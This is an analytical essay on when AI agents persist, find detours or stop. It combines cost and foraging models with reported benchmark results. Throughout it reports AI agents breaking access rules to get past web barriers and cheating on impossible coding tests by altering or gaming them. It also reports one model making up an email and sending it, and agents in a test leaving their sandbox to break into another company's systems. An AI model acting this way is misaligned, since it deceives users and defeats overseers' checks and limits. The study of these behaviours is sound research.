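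The results for reduced reasoning fit the idea that agents have to spend effort to find routes. With less reasoning, the share of cases in which Gemini achieved all the outcomes fell from 38% to 26%, and Muse Spark's fell from 52% to 44%. But Muse Spark's strict-pass rate fell far more, so much of its extra reasoning seems to have gone into following procedure.

Agents don't seem to have broken rules to save effort. They broke at least one rule in 28% of the runs that achieved every outcome. Across runs by the same model on the same case, agents took six more steps on average when they broke a rule than when they didn't.

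### Taking routes away

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse and removed routes. It gave agents 327 tasks in a simulated retail business with 1,665 software tools. Each tool turns one kind of information into another. For example, one might take an order number and return the status of a refund. The agent can't see the whole collection, so it has to search for tools by describing the information it has or wants. Every task needs at least five tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns.

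In the blocked version, the researchers replaced important tools with faulty or misleading ones but always left at least one working route. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks without blocking and about 30% when one route remained. When the researchers left only the longest route, it solved 11.36%.

Both mechanisms could produce these results. Blocking more routes reduced success for all four models in this part of the study, as we would expect if agents benefit from having more routes to choose from. A longer route takes more calls and can fail at more points, so succeeding takes more effort. But success would fall with more blocked routes or longer ones even if the agents were just as persistent, because an agent that tries the same number of routes will find fewer that work.

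In the failed runs, when an agent made a call that got it no closer to the answer, it had usually already found a tool that would have helped. This was true of 78.0% of such calls without blocking and 71.1% with it. The agent chose another tool instead, like Ben knowing about his neighbour's car but not thinking to ask for a lift. More options or lower costs would not fix this, because in the model's terms the agent has the detour on its list but has misjudged its odds of working.

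Agents also responded very differently after going wrong. In the version without blocking, GPT-5.4 explicitly gave up in 77% of its failures, excluding formatting errors, although it had been told in the prompt that every task was solvable. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without getting a usable answer in 91% of its failures. Ranking by persistence alone would put Gemini far above GPT-5.4, but the two solved almost the same share of tasks, 52.2% and 51.9%.

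The researchers also told agents to keep exploring, up to five times, whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer. Most models improved by less than 5 percentage points. If the agents had known of a good route and avoided it because of the effort, these prompts should have helped more.

There is some evidence that finding more routes helps. Across the ten models, success rate had a correlation of 0.90 with the number of new kinds of information an agent's tool searches uncovered. But Llama 3.3 70B solved only 19% of the tasks even though it uncovered about 19 kinds, nearly as many as GPT-5.4, which uncovered about 21. Searching for longer did not always uncover more. Gemini 3.5 Flash took 58 turns on average and uncovered about 25 kinds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 20 turns, uncovered 27 and solved 77% of the tasks.

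An agent must also notice that it needs a detour. The most harmful faulty tools returned a plausible but wrong value instead of an error message. After receiving such a value, GPT-5.4 used it in a later call 56% of the time. It was still following a route that no longer led to the answer, and had no reason to look for another.

### Barriers on the web

The third test measures separately whether an agent can find a way around a barrier and whether it can recognize that there isn't one. In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put barriers such as paywalls, dead links and login pages in front of web agents. Suppose a user wants a figure from a journal article, but the publisher's page requires a subscription. In the recoverable version of the task, a legitimate copy exists elsewhere, perhaps in a university archive. In the unrecoverable version, there are at most similar-looking articles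 with different figures. The agent should then report what stopped it, or ask the user for help if only the user can remove the barrier. A third version has no barrier.

The researchers tested 13 models on 225 requests, each in all three versions, on a simulated web. Average success fell from 89.4% without a barrier to 43.7% with one. Agents obtained the information legitimately in 35.2% of recoverable tasks and responded honestly and correctly in 58.0% of unrecoverable ones. In 11.0% of runs they broke an access rule. The averages conceal large differences:

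| Model | Recovery | Honest reporting | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.7% | 78.2% | 7.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.6% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
| MiniMax 3.1 Flash | 42.7% | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.1% | 61.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45.8% | 54.2% | 13.6% |

The two Qwen models come closest to showing the effect of greater capability. The larger one recovered four times as often, but it also broke more rules and was less reliable on tasks with no legitimate answer. It probably identified more places to look or made better use of what it found. Less computation per attempt is an unlikely explanation for the improvement, because a larger model generally needs more computation for each step. The models also belong to different generations, so size may not be the main reason for the difference.

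Willingness to spend effort does not explain the results well either. DeepSeek averaged more than 37 steps on unrecoverable tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged fewer than 10 on both kinds of blocked task. Yet their recovery rates were close, at 52.0% and 48.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have been better at working out where to look, and it stopped much sooner on unrecoverable tasks.

The researchers also replayed 180 barriers from real websites, where agents recovered 70.1% of the time, twice as often as on the simulated web. On the simulated web, a general search mostly returned lookalikes. Finding the legitimate copies required archives and specialist indexes and took 4.2 steps on average. On the real web, an ordinary search sometimes found a copy straight away. Agents did better when alternatives were easier to discover, which fits the option mechanism. The cost mechanism predicts the same difference,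 because a route that is easier to discover also takes less effort to use.

DeepSeek's recovery rate on the simulated web also rose, from 52.0% to 62.7%, when the researchers gave it the access rules and a checklist for its final report. The rules told it to use official interfaces or other authoritative sources when a site didn't allow automated access, which may have suggested new routes. But the rules also made violations less common, which could explain part of the rise, because a recovery that broke a rule did not count. To test whether agents fail to find detours or refuse to take them, Liu, Sun and colleagues could tell an agent exactly where the legitimate copy is and vary only the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent that ignored the distant copies would then be refusing them.

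A wider search also turns up routes that an agent should not take. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into another company's systems in pursuit of what OpenAI (2026) called "a rather narrow testing goal". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible. However, the company had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

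## When capability shortens the pursuit: learning and better uses of time

In the basic model, the agent knows the odds of every detour, so a failure never changes its view of the next attempt. In practice, repeated failure is often a sign that the goal can't be reached. An agent that takes this into account will eventually give up even when attempts take very little time or effort, and a more skilled agent may give up after fewer attempts. A more capable agent may also stop sooner because it has better uses for its time.

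### When the goal may be impossible

Suppose someone is trying to mend an old radio that may be beyond repair. A working radio is worth 10 to them. If the radio can be mended, each attempt works with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts. If it can't, every attempt fails. Let b be the repairer's estimate of the probability that it can be mended, starting at 80%.

A failed attempt has probability 1 − p if the radio can be mended and 1 if it can't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the new belief:

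b becomes b(1 − p) / (1 − bp)

The repairer starts with odds of 4 to 1 (80%) that the radio can be mended, and each failure multiplies those odds by 1 − p. With p = 0.2, one failure lowers the belief to 76%, and five lower it to 57%.

The next attempt succeeds with probability bp, so it is worth making if:

b × p × V > c

The price of success is now c/(bp), which rises with every failure. If an attempt costs 1, the price starts at 6.25 and reaches about 11 after seven failures, more than the radio is worth. A repairer certain that the radio could be mended would face a constant price of 5 and never give up.

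The repairer only has to consider the next attempt when deciding whether to continue. Each failure can only lower confidence in success, so an attempt that isn't worth making now won't become worth making later. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) proves a general version of this rule for searches in which the value of one more step can never recover. The rule fails in Ross's search for a hidden object, where finding one box empty makes the others more promising.

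Putting the belief after n failures into the rule shows when the repairer stops. It is after the first whole number of failures, n, that satisfies:

n ≥ ln[4(pV/c − 1)] / ln[1/(1 − p)]

Here are three repairers who value the radio equally and start with the same belief:

| Repairer | Cost c | Success odds p | Stops when belief falls to | Most attempts | Spending if all fail | Chance of success if the radio can be mended |
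|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 7 | 7 | 79% |
| Quick | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% | 20 | 2 | 98.8% |
| Skilled | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% | 8 | 0.8 | 99.6% |

The quick repairer's attempts cost a tenth as much as the slow repairer's, but the quick repairer makes only about three times as many. Another tenfold fall in cost, to 0.01, would raise the limit from 20 to 30. A lower cost lets the repairer continue at a lower belief, but each failure shrinks the belief by a constant factor, so each tenfold fall in cost adds only about ten attempts. As before, raising the goal's value tenfold would have the same effect.

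The skilled repairer gives up after eight failures, although the attempts cost no more than the quick repairer's. If the radio could be mended, the skilled repairer would have even odds of success on each attempt and would probably have mended it by then. After eight failures, the skilled repairer puts the chance that the radio can be mended at 1.5%, while the quick repairer still puts it at 40%.

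If we ranked the three by how many attempts they were prepared to make, the quick repairer would come far ahead of the other two. But the skilled repairer is the most likely to succeed if success is possible, and wastes the least if it isn't. The number of attempts can even rise and then fall as skill improves. With the cost fixed at 0.1:

| Success odds p | Most attempts | Chance of success if possible |
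|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.025 | 71 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 99.9% |

A complete beginner doesn't try to repair the radio. Someone with a little skill finds the attempt worthwhile but learns very little from each failure, so they keep trying for a long time. An expert is nearly sure after only three failures that the radio is beyond repair.

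This assumes that if the radio can be mended, the attempts are independent. Someone who tries the same wrong fix eight times learns much less than someone who makes eight independent attempts. Greater skill may also make a repairer more confident at the start, but this has a small effect. If the skilled repairer began 95% sure instead of 80%, the limit would rise from 8 attempts to 10.

### Better uses of time

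Time spent on the radio can't go into other work. Economists call the value of the best alternative the *opportunity cost*. Suppose the radio can definitely be mended, each attempt takes two hours and works half the time, and the repairer could earn 2 an hour from other jobs. Each attempt then costs 4 in lost earnings. Success takes two attempts on average, so the price of success is 8. This is below the radio's value of 10, so the repairer should try.

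| Change in ability | Hours per attempt | Earnings per hour elsewhere | Earnings forgone | Price of success | Try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Twice as fast at everything | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Twice as fast at this radio only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Twice as fast at this radio, three times as productive elsewhere | 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | No |

If the repairer becomes twice as fast at everything, an attempt takes half as long, but each hour is worth twice as much. The earnings forgone don't change, and neither does the decision. More generally, if an attempt takes t hours, other work pays w an hour, and ability speeds up the detour by a factor k and the alternatives by a factor a, then an attempt costs:

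(a/k) × w × t

Capability makes the agent more persistent only if it improves the detour faster than the alternatives. If the alternatives improve faster, the agent quits sooner, even though it is better at the detour too. A student might spend a weekend repairing an old radio, but ten years later, as a surgeon, throw one away after ten minutes because she has better uses for her time.

This applies only to the part of the cost that is time the agent could spend on something else, not to fixed costs such as a permit fee. An AI agent can often run as several copies at once, so working on one task need not take time from another. Each copy does use computing power, and how much that matters depends on what else the computers could be doing.

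### When to leave a patch

The radio's benefit comes all at once, but many pursuits yield benefits gradually, at a falling rate. Someone picking berries finds plenty at first and then has to search harder for each one. At some point, they should walk to another bush.

The standard analysis is Eric Charnov's *marginal value theorem* (1976). Charnov was studying animals that feed in patches and travel between them. A forager that wants the most food per hour should leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. If all patches are alike, F(t) is the amount gathered after t minutes in one, and T is the travel time between them, then the best time to leave satisfies:

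F′(t) = F(t) / (T + t)

The left side is the yield from the next minute in this patch, and the right side is the yield from an average minute. For example, suppose each bush yields F(t) = 90t/(4 + t) berries after t minutes of picking.

If the bushes are nine minutes apart, the picker should stay for six minutes and take 54 berries. By then the bush is yielding 3.6 berries a minute, which is also the average over the whole 15-minute cycle (54/15). If the bushes are one minute apart, the picker should leave after two minutes with 30 berries, while the bush is still yielding 10 a minute. The picker then collects berries nearly three times as fast as when the bushes are nine minutes apart, though leaving so soon may look half-hearted.

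A forager should also leave a patch sooner when the other patches are richer. *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience* gives the example of a tree with 10 apples, which a picker should leave sooner if the average tree has 20 than if it has 5.

Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, worked out which predictions of the theorem hold in general. If some patches improve, a forager should always spend less time in the other patches it uses. If every patch becomes richer by the same factor and travel times stay the same, the best time to leave doesn't change. If gathering and travel both speed up by the same factor, the forager leaves sooner but takes the same amount from each patch. For the berry bushes, starting from a nine-minute walk:

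| Change | Minutes at each bush | Berries from each bush |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 54 |
| Twice as many berries on every bush | 6 | 108 |
| Picks and walks twice as fast | 3 | 54 |
| Picks twice as fast | 4.2 | 61 |
| Walks twice as fast | 4.2 | 46 |

All three improvements in speed shorten the stay. But a faster picker strips the bush more thoroughly, while a faster walker strips it less. So whether capability has made the picker more or less persistent depends on whether we measure persistence by minutes spent or berries picked.

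Calcagno and colleagues also showed that, contrary to common belief, foragers should not always stay longer in better patches. A longer stay is justified only if the improvement raises what the patch yields near the end of the visit. If one rare bush has twice as many berries as the rest, the picker should spend about ten minutes there instead of six. If it has the usual number of berries but yields them twice as fast, the picker should spend only about five minutes, because the bush is nearly bare by then.

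Animals seem to respond to their surroundings in this way. In *Hunting by expectation or optimal foraging* (1974), Krebs, Ryan and Charnov hid pieces of mealworm in artificial pine cones and let black-capped chickadees search for them in a large aviary. They measured how long a bird stayed in a patch after its last catch. Within one environment, this giving-up time was the same for every type of patch, and shorter in environments where the birds caught food faster on average.

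Le Heron, Kolling and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging*, found a similar effect in people. In a computer game, 39 volunteers collected milk from fields where the flow gradually slowed, and moving to a new field took six seconds. On the rich farm half of the fields were high-yield, and on the poor farm half were low-yield. Players left fields 3.6 seconds later on the poor farm. They stayed longer than the theorem's optimum on both farms, but the milk flow at which they left differed between the farms by almost exactly the amount it predicts.

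In a second experiment, 29 older volunteers played once after taking cabergoline, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors, and once after a placebo. On the drug, they left fields on the poor farm much earlier. Le Heron and colleagues concluded that dopamine affects how people weigh the rewards available elsewhere, not how they value the reward in front of them. If so, a drug can make someone give up sooner without making the current goal less attractive.

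In Charnov's model, the forager already knows how good its environment is. *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) considers foragers that must infer what kind of patch they are in. If patches differ in quality but don't run out, the forager should leave when the evidence that it is in a high-yielding patch falls below a threshold, much as the repairer stops when belief falls too low. If foraging depletes the patches, Charnov's rule works best across a wide range of conditions.

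### Long failures in people and reasoning models

An agent that stops at the right time fails slowly, as we would expect of one that doesn't know when to quit, so we can't recognise poor stopping from slow failures alone. The slow repairer takes 3.1 attempts on average when it succeeds but always takes the full seven when it fails, because it only gives up after using every attempt worth making.

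*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared the lengths of successful and failed attempts by people and by reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. It used existing data on problems that both had attempted, and measured length in seconds for people and in tokens of written reasoning for models.

The main test was a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule and fill in a grid. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to take the models longer, though the correlation was weak. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts lasted about 31% longer than their successful ones. In a joint analysis, the length of a successful attempt relative to a failed one was about half as great for models as for people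 (a difference of −0.66 log units, 95% interval −0.81 to −0.50).

Anyone who stops at the right time should spend longer on failures than on successes, so the human result needs more explanation than the models' result. Some people may quit almost at once. Suppose half of a group give up on a solvable puzzle after one attempt, the other half are willing to make 20, and each attempt has a one in five chance of success. Failures then last 1.3 attempts on average and successes 4.1, because most failures come from people who stopped after one attempt.

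The records of people's actions on the grid fit this explanation. Among failed attempts, the shortest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the longest quarter had a median of 79. When Wang controlled for the number of edits, the difference in length between people's successes and failures fell by about half. Some people worked hard and failed, while others stopped early, perhaps because they thought they were unlikely to solve the puzzle or didn't care enough about it.

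The models may have continued for too long. The lengths alone can't show this, but the text of the attempts provides a little more evidence. At a given length, failed attempts at the visual puzzles contained more hesitation words, such as "wait" and "actually". In a separate test of reasoning about relationships, failed attempts repeated more of their own wording. Repeating the same reasoning is unlikely to improve the answer, so these attempts were probably less likely to succeed than their length suggests.

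In Wang's account, the solver, like the repairer, should continue if the expected improvement from another step outweighs the computation it takes. A model might break this rule by overestimating what another step will achieve. Or training may have rewarded features of longer answers, in which case continuing would serve the objective the model learned even when it no longer improved accuracy. To find out whether the extra reasoning is useful, Wang proposes randomly assigning different token limits to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, the long failures would be part of a policy that improves accuracy overall. If accuracy levelled off, the model would be wasting computation beyond that point.

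The results were less clear on the other tasks. On short questions about physical and social situations, the differences were in the same directions as on the visual puzzles, but the human difference could have been chance. On the relational problems, when Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer for both. A joint analysis still found a difference between the groups, but each model made only five to eight mistakes, so this test deserves little weight.

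Each model also had only one scored attempt at each problem, so we can't tell from the data whether a model takes longer when it fails a puzzle than when it solves that same puzzle on another try. All six were openly available models, such as DeepSeek-R1, and the four with the most data failed between 80% and 95% of the visual puzzles. Current models are much stronger and may stop at different points.

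### Failing to notice that a task is hopeless

An agent may keep trying for a long time because each attempt costs little, or because it isn't learning from its failures. The quick repairer is right to make 20 attempts. If the slow repairer never revised the initial belief of 80%, every attempt would seem worth 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6, which is more than its cost of 1, so the repairer would never stop. If the slow repairer gave each failure half its proper weight, the limit would be 13 attempts instead of 7. That is still fewer than the quick repairer makes, but the last six would be a mistake.

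We can tell these cases apart by giving the agent clear evidence that the goal is impossible. If someone shows the quick repairer that an irreplaceable part is missing, it should stop at once, even if another attempt would take little effort. An agent that carries on either hasn't understood the evidence or isn't acting on it. By contrast, when a web agent in the AgentHeal experiments spent dozens of steps looking for a page that didn't exist, it may have had no clear sign that the search was hopeless.

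Such evidence can be worth looking for. Without a test, the slow repairer has a 63% chance of success and spends 4.6 on average, for an expected gain of about 1.8. If a perfect test could show whether the radio was fixable, the repairer would work on a fixable radio until it was fixed, which takes five attempts on average, and would never start on an unfixable one. The expected gain would be 4 before paying for the test, so the test is worth up to 2.2, which is more than the cost of two attempts. An agent that becomes better at checking whether a goal is possible would therefore give up at once on some tasks and persist much longer on others.

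*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that use software tools notice when a task is impossible. The researchers took tasks from four existing tests, had three leading models solve them, and identified the tools that every successful run had used. They then removed those tools, which left 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Reviewers checked 283 of them and confirmed that about 95% were impossible.

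The agents could see which tools they had. Their instructions told them to check whether the task was possible before starting, to stop and name what was missing if it wasn't, and not to try workarounds. The *false continue rate* is the share of impossible tasks on which an agent failed to stop. These are the results for five of the nine models in the main comparison:

| Model | Success on the original tasks | False continue rate | Tokens used when it continued and failed, relative to stopping early |
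|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 4.5 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 2.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 2.9 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 5.0 times |

Solving the tasks and recognising impossible ones were clearly different abilities. The largest and smallest Qwen models solved almost the same share of the original tasks, but the smallest failed to stop far more often on the impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks than either but was the best at stopping. Larger models were not consistently better at stopping, since the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, failed to stop more often than the version with 70 billion.

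Continuing in these cases wasn't justified even at a very low cost, because the chance of success was zero without the necessary tool. In terms of the detour-cost model, the agents overestimated their chance of success, even though the list of tools should have lowered their estimate before they made any attempt. They did worst on simulated customer-service tasks, which involve long conversations and several dependent steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to stop on 99% of these, perhaps because it is harder to see in advance that a tool will be needed late in a long task.

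However, not every false continuation was a stubborn pursuit. Cheng and colleagues counted an agent as continuing unless it clearly said that it was stopping, so an agent that suggested outside services the user could try might count too. They also examined 100 runs they had classed as correct answers to impossible tasks. In 91 of them, the agent had answered without using any of the required tools, perhaps because the test was in its training data. Skipping the tools breaks the instructions, but it doesn't involve a long search for a detour. It is unclear how common such answers were, because the paper gives the same count for them as for all false continuations.

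The short tasks also limited the waste. No run lasted more than ten turns, and even failed runs typically used fewer than 11,000 tokens. An agent that misses the same kind of evidence at the start of a day-long project could waste far more.

Failures to stop fell sharply when one model planned the task and another carried it out. On its own, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B failed to stop on 57.8% of the impossible tasks. When it planned for GPT-OSS-120B, the pair failed to stop on only 2.6%. The researchers suggest that a planner has to list what the task requires before work starts, which makes a missing tool easier to spot. If that is right, Qwen could already recognise most of the impossible tasks but didn't check for missing tools when working alone.

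But Cheng and colleagues tested the pairs only on impossible tasks, where an agent that always refused would get a perfect score. To tell whether planning improves judgement or just makes agents quicker to refuse, we would also need to know how often the pairs give up on tasks they could finish.

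## Rules, harms and permission to stop

Some routes are easy to take but would break a rule or hurt someone. Suppose the flood has closed every road to the dinner, and Ana's only way through is across a farmer's newly sown field. A better car would get her across faster but ruin just as much of the crop. If Ana cares about the crop, that damage counts against the route, and better driving won't reduce it.

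A route can therefore have two kinds of cost. The *resource cost*, c, is the time, effort, computation or money it takes, which capability divides by k. The *objective cost*, d, is a loss that the agent's own objective assigns to the route, such as a broken rule or harm to someone. If each attempt incurs both, the agent takes the route when:

pV > c/k + d

Take a forbidden route that works with probability 0.9 and has a resource cost of 12, for an agent whose goal is worth 10. The expected benefit is 9, so the agent takes the route only if the total cost is below 9:

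| Objective cost d | Total cost at k = 1 | At k = 2 | At k = 3 | At k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12: refuse | 6: take | 4: take | 0.12: take |
| 4 | 16: refuse | 10: refuse | 8: take | 4.12: take |
| 10 | 22: refuse | 16: refuse | 14: refuse | 10.12: refuse |

At k = 1 all three agents refuse, so a test at that level can't show how they differ. Only difficulty holds back the agent with d = 0, and it takes the route once k passes 1.33. The agent with d = 4 takes it once k passes 2.4. The agent with d = 10 would refuse even if the route took no effort. As capability grows, difficulty stops restraining the agents, and only an objective that gives the rule enough weight still does.

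It can be hard to tell whether the weight is enough. With d = 8.9, the agent refuses the route at every k up to 120 and takes it above that. A d of 9.5 rules out the route at p = 0.9, but if capability also raises p to 0.99, the expected benefit is 9.9 and the agent takes the route once k passes 30. Only an objective cost of at least V rules out the route however much costs and odds improve.

An objective cost, like the permit fee, means that a capable agent is no longer equivalent to an eager one. If V were raised to 25, the agent with d = 10 would take the route even at k = 1, because the expected benefit of 22.5 would exceed the total cost of 22.

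### Penalties and prohibitions

A fine that the agent pays only if someone catches it is not an objective cost in this sense. Suppose the fine is 20 and the agent has a 50% chance of getting caught. The expected fine of 10 is enough to deter it. But if greater skill cuts that chance to 10%, the expected fine falls to 2, and at k = 2 the agent takes the route for a total cost of 8.

A flat prohibition rules out a route however much the goal is worth. This is its main advantage over a finite penalty, which a valuable enough goal can always outweigh. But agents are often unsure whether a route would break a rule. With a finite penalty of 10, a 1% chance of breaking it adds only 0.1 to the expected cost. If the agent treats the prohibition as an infinite penalty, the same 1% chance rules the route out, and the agent may be unable to do anything. In practice, it needs a threshold for how likely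 a violation must be before it rules out a route. A flat prohibition would also wrongly stop Ana from crossing the field when she has to do so to get someone to hospital.

The wording of a rule matters too. If Ana's rule is "never drive across a field", a resourceful driver may find a way through an orchard and do as much damage. A penalty in the objective for the damage itself covers both routes, as long as the agent recognises the damage.

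### What stopping is worth

Whether a route is worth trying also depends on the outside option, W, which is what the agent gets by stopping. Let S be the value of success. If the agent can still stop after a failed attempt, trying a permitted route is worthwhile when:

pS + (1 − p)W − c > W

which simplifies to:

p(S − W) > c

The value of the goal, V, is therefore S − W. If the value of success, S, stays at 10, raising W from 0 to 8 lowers the highest cost the agent will accept per success from 10 to 2.

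Raising W to 8 cuts the expected benefit of the forbidden route from 9 to 1.8. With d = 0, the agent still takes the route, but only once k passes 6.7 instead of 1.33. With d = 4, it no longer takes the route at any k. A modest objective cost is therefore enough to deter the agent when it has a good outside option.

But if a user punishes honest reports of failure, so that stopping is worth −5, the expected benefit of the forbidden route rises to 13.5. Even the agent with d = 10 then takes it once k passes 3.4.

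### When an honest route exists

Greater capability can also lead an agent to break a rule less often. Suppose the agent with d = 4 and W = 0 has a permitted route as well, with the same odds of 0.9 and a resource cost of 30:

| k | What the agent does | How often it breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.4 | Gives up | Never |
| 2.4 to 3.3 | Tries the forbidden route only | Always |
| 3.3 to 4.5 | Tries the forbidden route, then the permitted one | Always |
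| Above 4.5 | Tries the permitted route, then the forbidden one | 10% of the time |

Above 4.5, the permitted route takes so little effort that avoiding the objective cost is worth the extra work. The agent gives the rule the same weight throughout. Measuring that weight requires tasks with no permitted route.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such tasks from the software faults in SWE-bench and the programming puzzles in another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Each problem has a description of what the code should do and tests to check it. The researchers used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the description. In the one-off version, one test expects the wrong value, for example 5 where the correct result is 4. In the conflicting version, the tests require both values.

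The researchers told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passes must have cheated. They use the pass rate as the cheating rate. For the software tasks, they checked that neither the original correct solution nor the unchanged code would pass. This left 349 software tasks in each version, alongside 103 puzzles.

Even with prompts written to discourage cheating, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Across the eight models tested, those that did better on the original problems generally cheated more. Claude models were an exception, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Sonnet 3.7.

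We would expect this general trend if difficulty had been holding the weaker models back. But models from different developers may also differ in how much weight they give to rules. And an agent counts as cheating only if it passes, so a weak agent that tries to cheat and fails looks honest.

Variations in the tasks provide better evidence. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a complicated program takes longer to understand, even for an agent looking only for a shortcut. If so, the result fits the detour-cost model. On the software tasks, agents with more tools did better at honest work and also cheated more. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised average success on ordinary software tasks from 80% to 83% and cheating on conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. An agent that gives a rule only modest weight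 would behave this way, cheating after its honest attempts had failed.

Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but it also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Detecting cheating afterwards was less reliable. Other language models that read the records caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on the more complex software tasks, so a penalty that depends on detection would be weaker on the software tasks.

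### Wording and a way out

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the agents cheated. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting puzzles, all of which forbade changing the tests. With the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. With the strictest, which also told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong and not to shape their code to fit it, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to success on ordinary puzzles, so they seem to have changed what the agents were trying to do rather than their ability.

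The strict prompt had a smaller effect on the conflicting software tasks. Compared with a looser prompt, it lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The OpenAI models often left the tests alone, as instructed, but cheated in other ways, while the Claude models mostly broke the instruction.

In the main experiment, agents had to keep submitting for a fixed number of turns, so reporting a faulty test didn't end the task. The researchers then gave them the option to flag a task for a human, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting software tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Success on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

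A higher W would produce these falls, but the instruction may have changed the objective too. An agent told to flag faulty tasks can infer that the user prefers a report to a pass. That could increase the objective cost of cheating or make a report count as a success. An agent that flags a task early also has no later turns in which to cheat. Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the instruction the same and varying whether a person corrects the flagged task and hands it back or discards it.

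The model offers one possible explanation for Opus 4.1. Suppose an agent gives the rule no weight and the shortcut has a cost of only 0.5. Raising W, the value of the outside option, from 0 to 8 cuts the expected benefit of cheating from 9 to 1.8. That is still more than 0.5, so the agent would keep cheating. But Opus 4.1 may also have failed to recognise that the tests were wrong, and so had no reason to flag them.

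### More capable models that cheat less

Developers now publish similar tests in their system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a set of impossible coding tasks, on which the model can keep trying until it either gives up or cheats. Anthropic ran them once with minimal instructions and once with a prompt that discouraged cheating and asked the model to say if the task was infeasible. It also measured cheating on difficult problems that it had not designed to be impossible, chosen because earlier models had often cheated on them:

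| Model | Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | Impossible tasks, cheating discouraged | Other difficult problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% | 6% |

Haiku, the smallest of the four models, cheated least on impossible tasks with minimal instructions and most on the other problems. This matches the two-route example. A more capable model has less need for a shortcut when it can solve the problem honestly, but finds one more easily when it can't. The differences on the other problems are small, though, and the models differ in more than capability.

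When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, it was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to exploit the most blatant opportunities to cheat, but more likely to use milder workarounds. For example, when asked to forward an email that didn't exist, it sometimes made one up and sent it. It used such workarounds even when the instructions discouraged them.

Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, and Anthropic described it as its most capable model to date. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its system card, gives these cheating rates on impossible tasks:

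| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, minimal instructions | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding, cheating discouraged | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, neutral instructions | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Computer use, cheating discouraged | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The coding figures for Opus 4.6 differ from those in its own card, so we should compare models only within one card. Within one card, the more capable model, Mythos Preview, cheated less in all four conditions. Lower costs and better odds can't explain this, because on a task with no honest route they can only make cheating more attractive. Training may have given Mythos Preview a higher objective cost for cheating or a better outside option. It may also have been better at recognising which shortcuts the user would object to. It could still be very persistent, and made 847 attempts in a row to get round a tool that returned no output.

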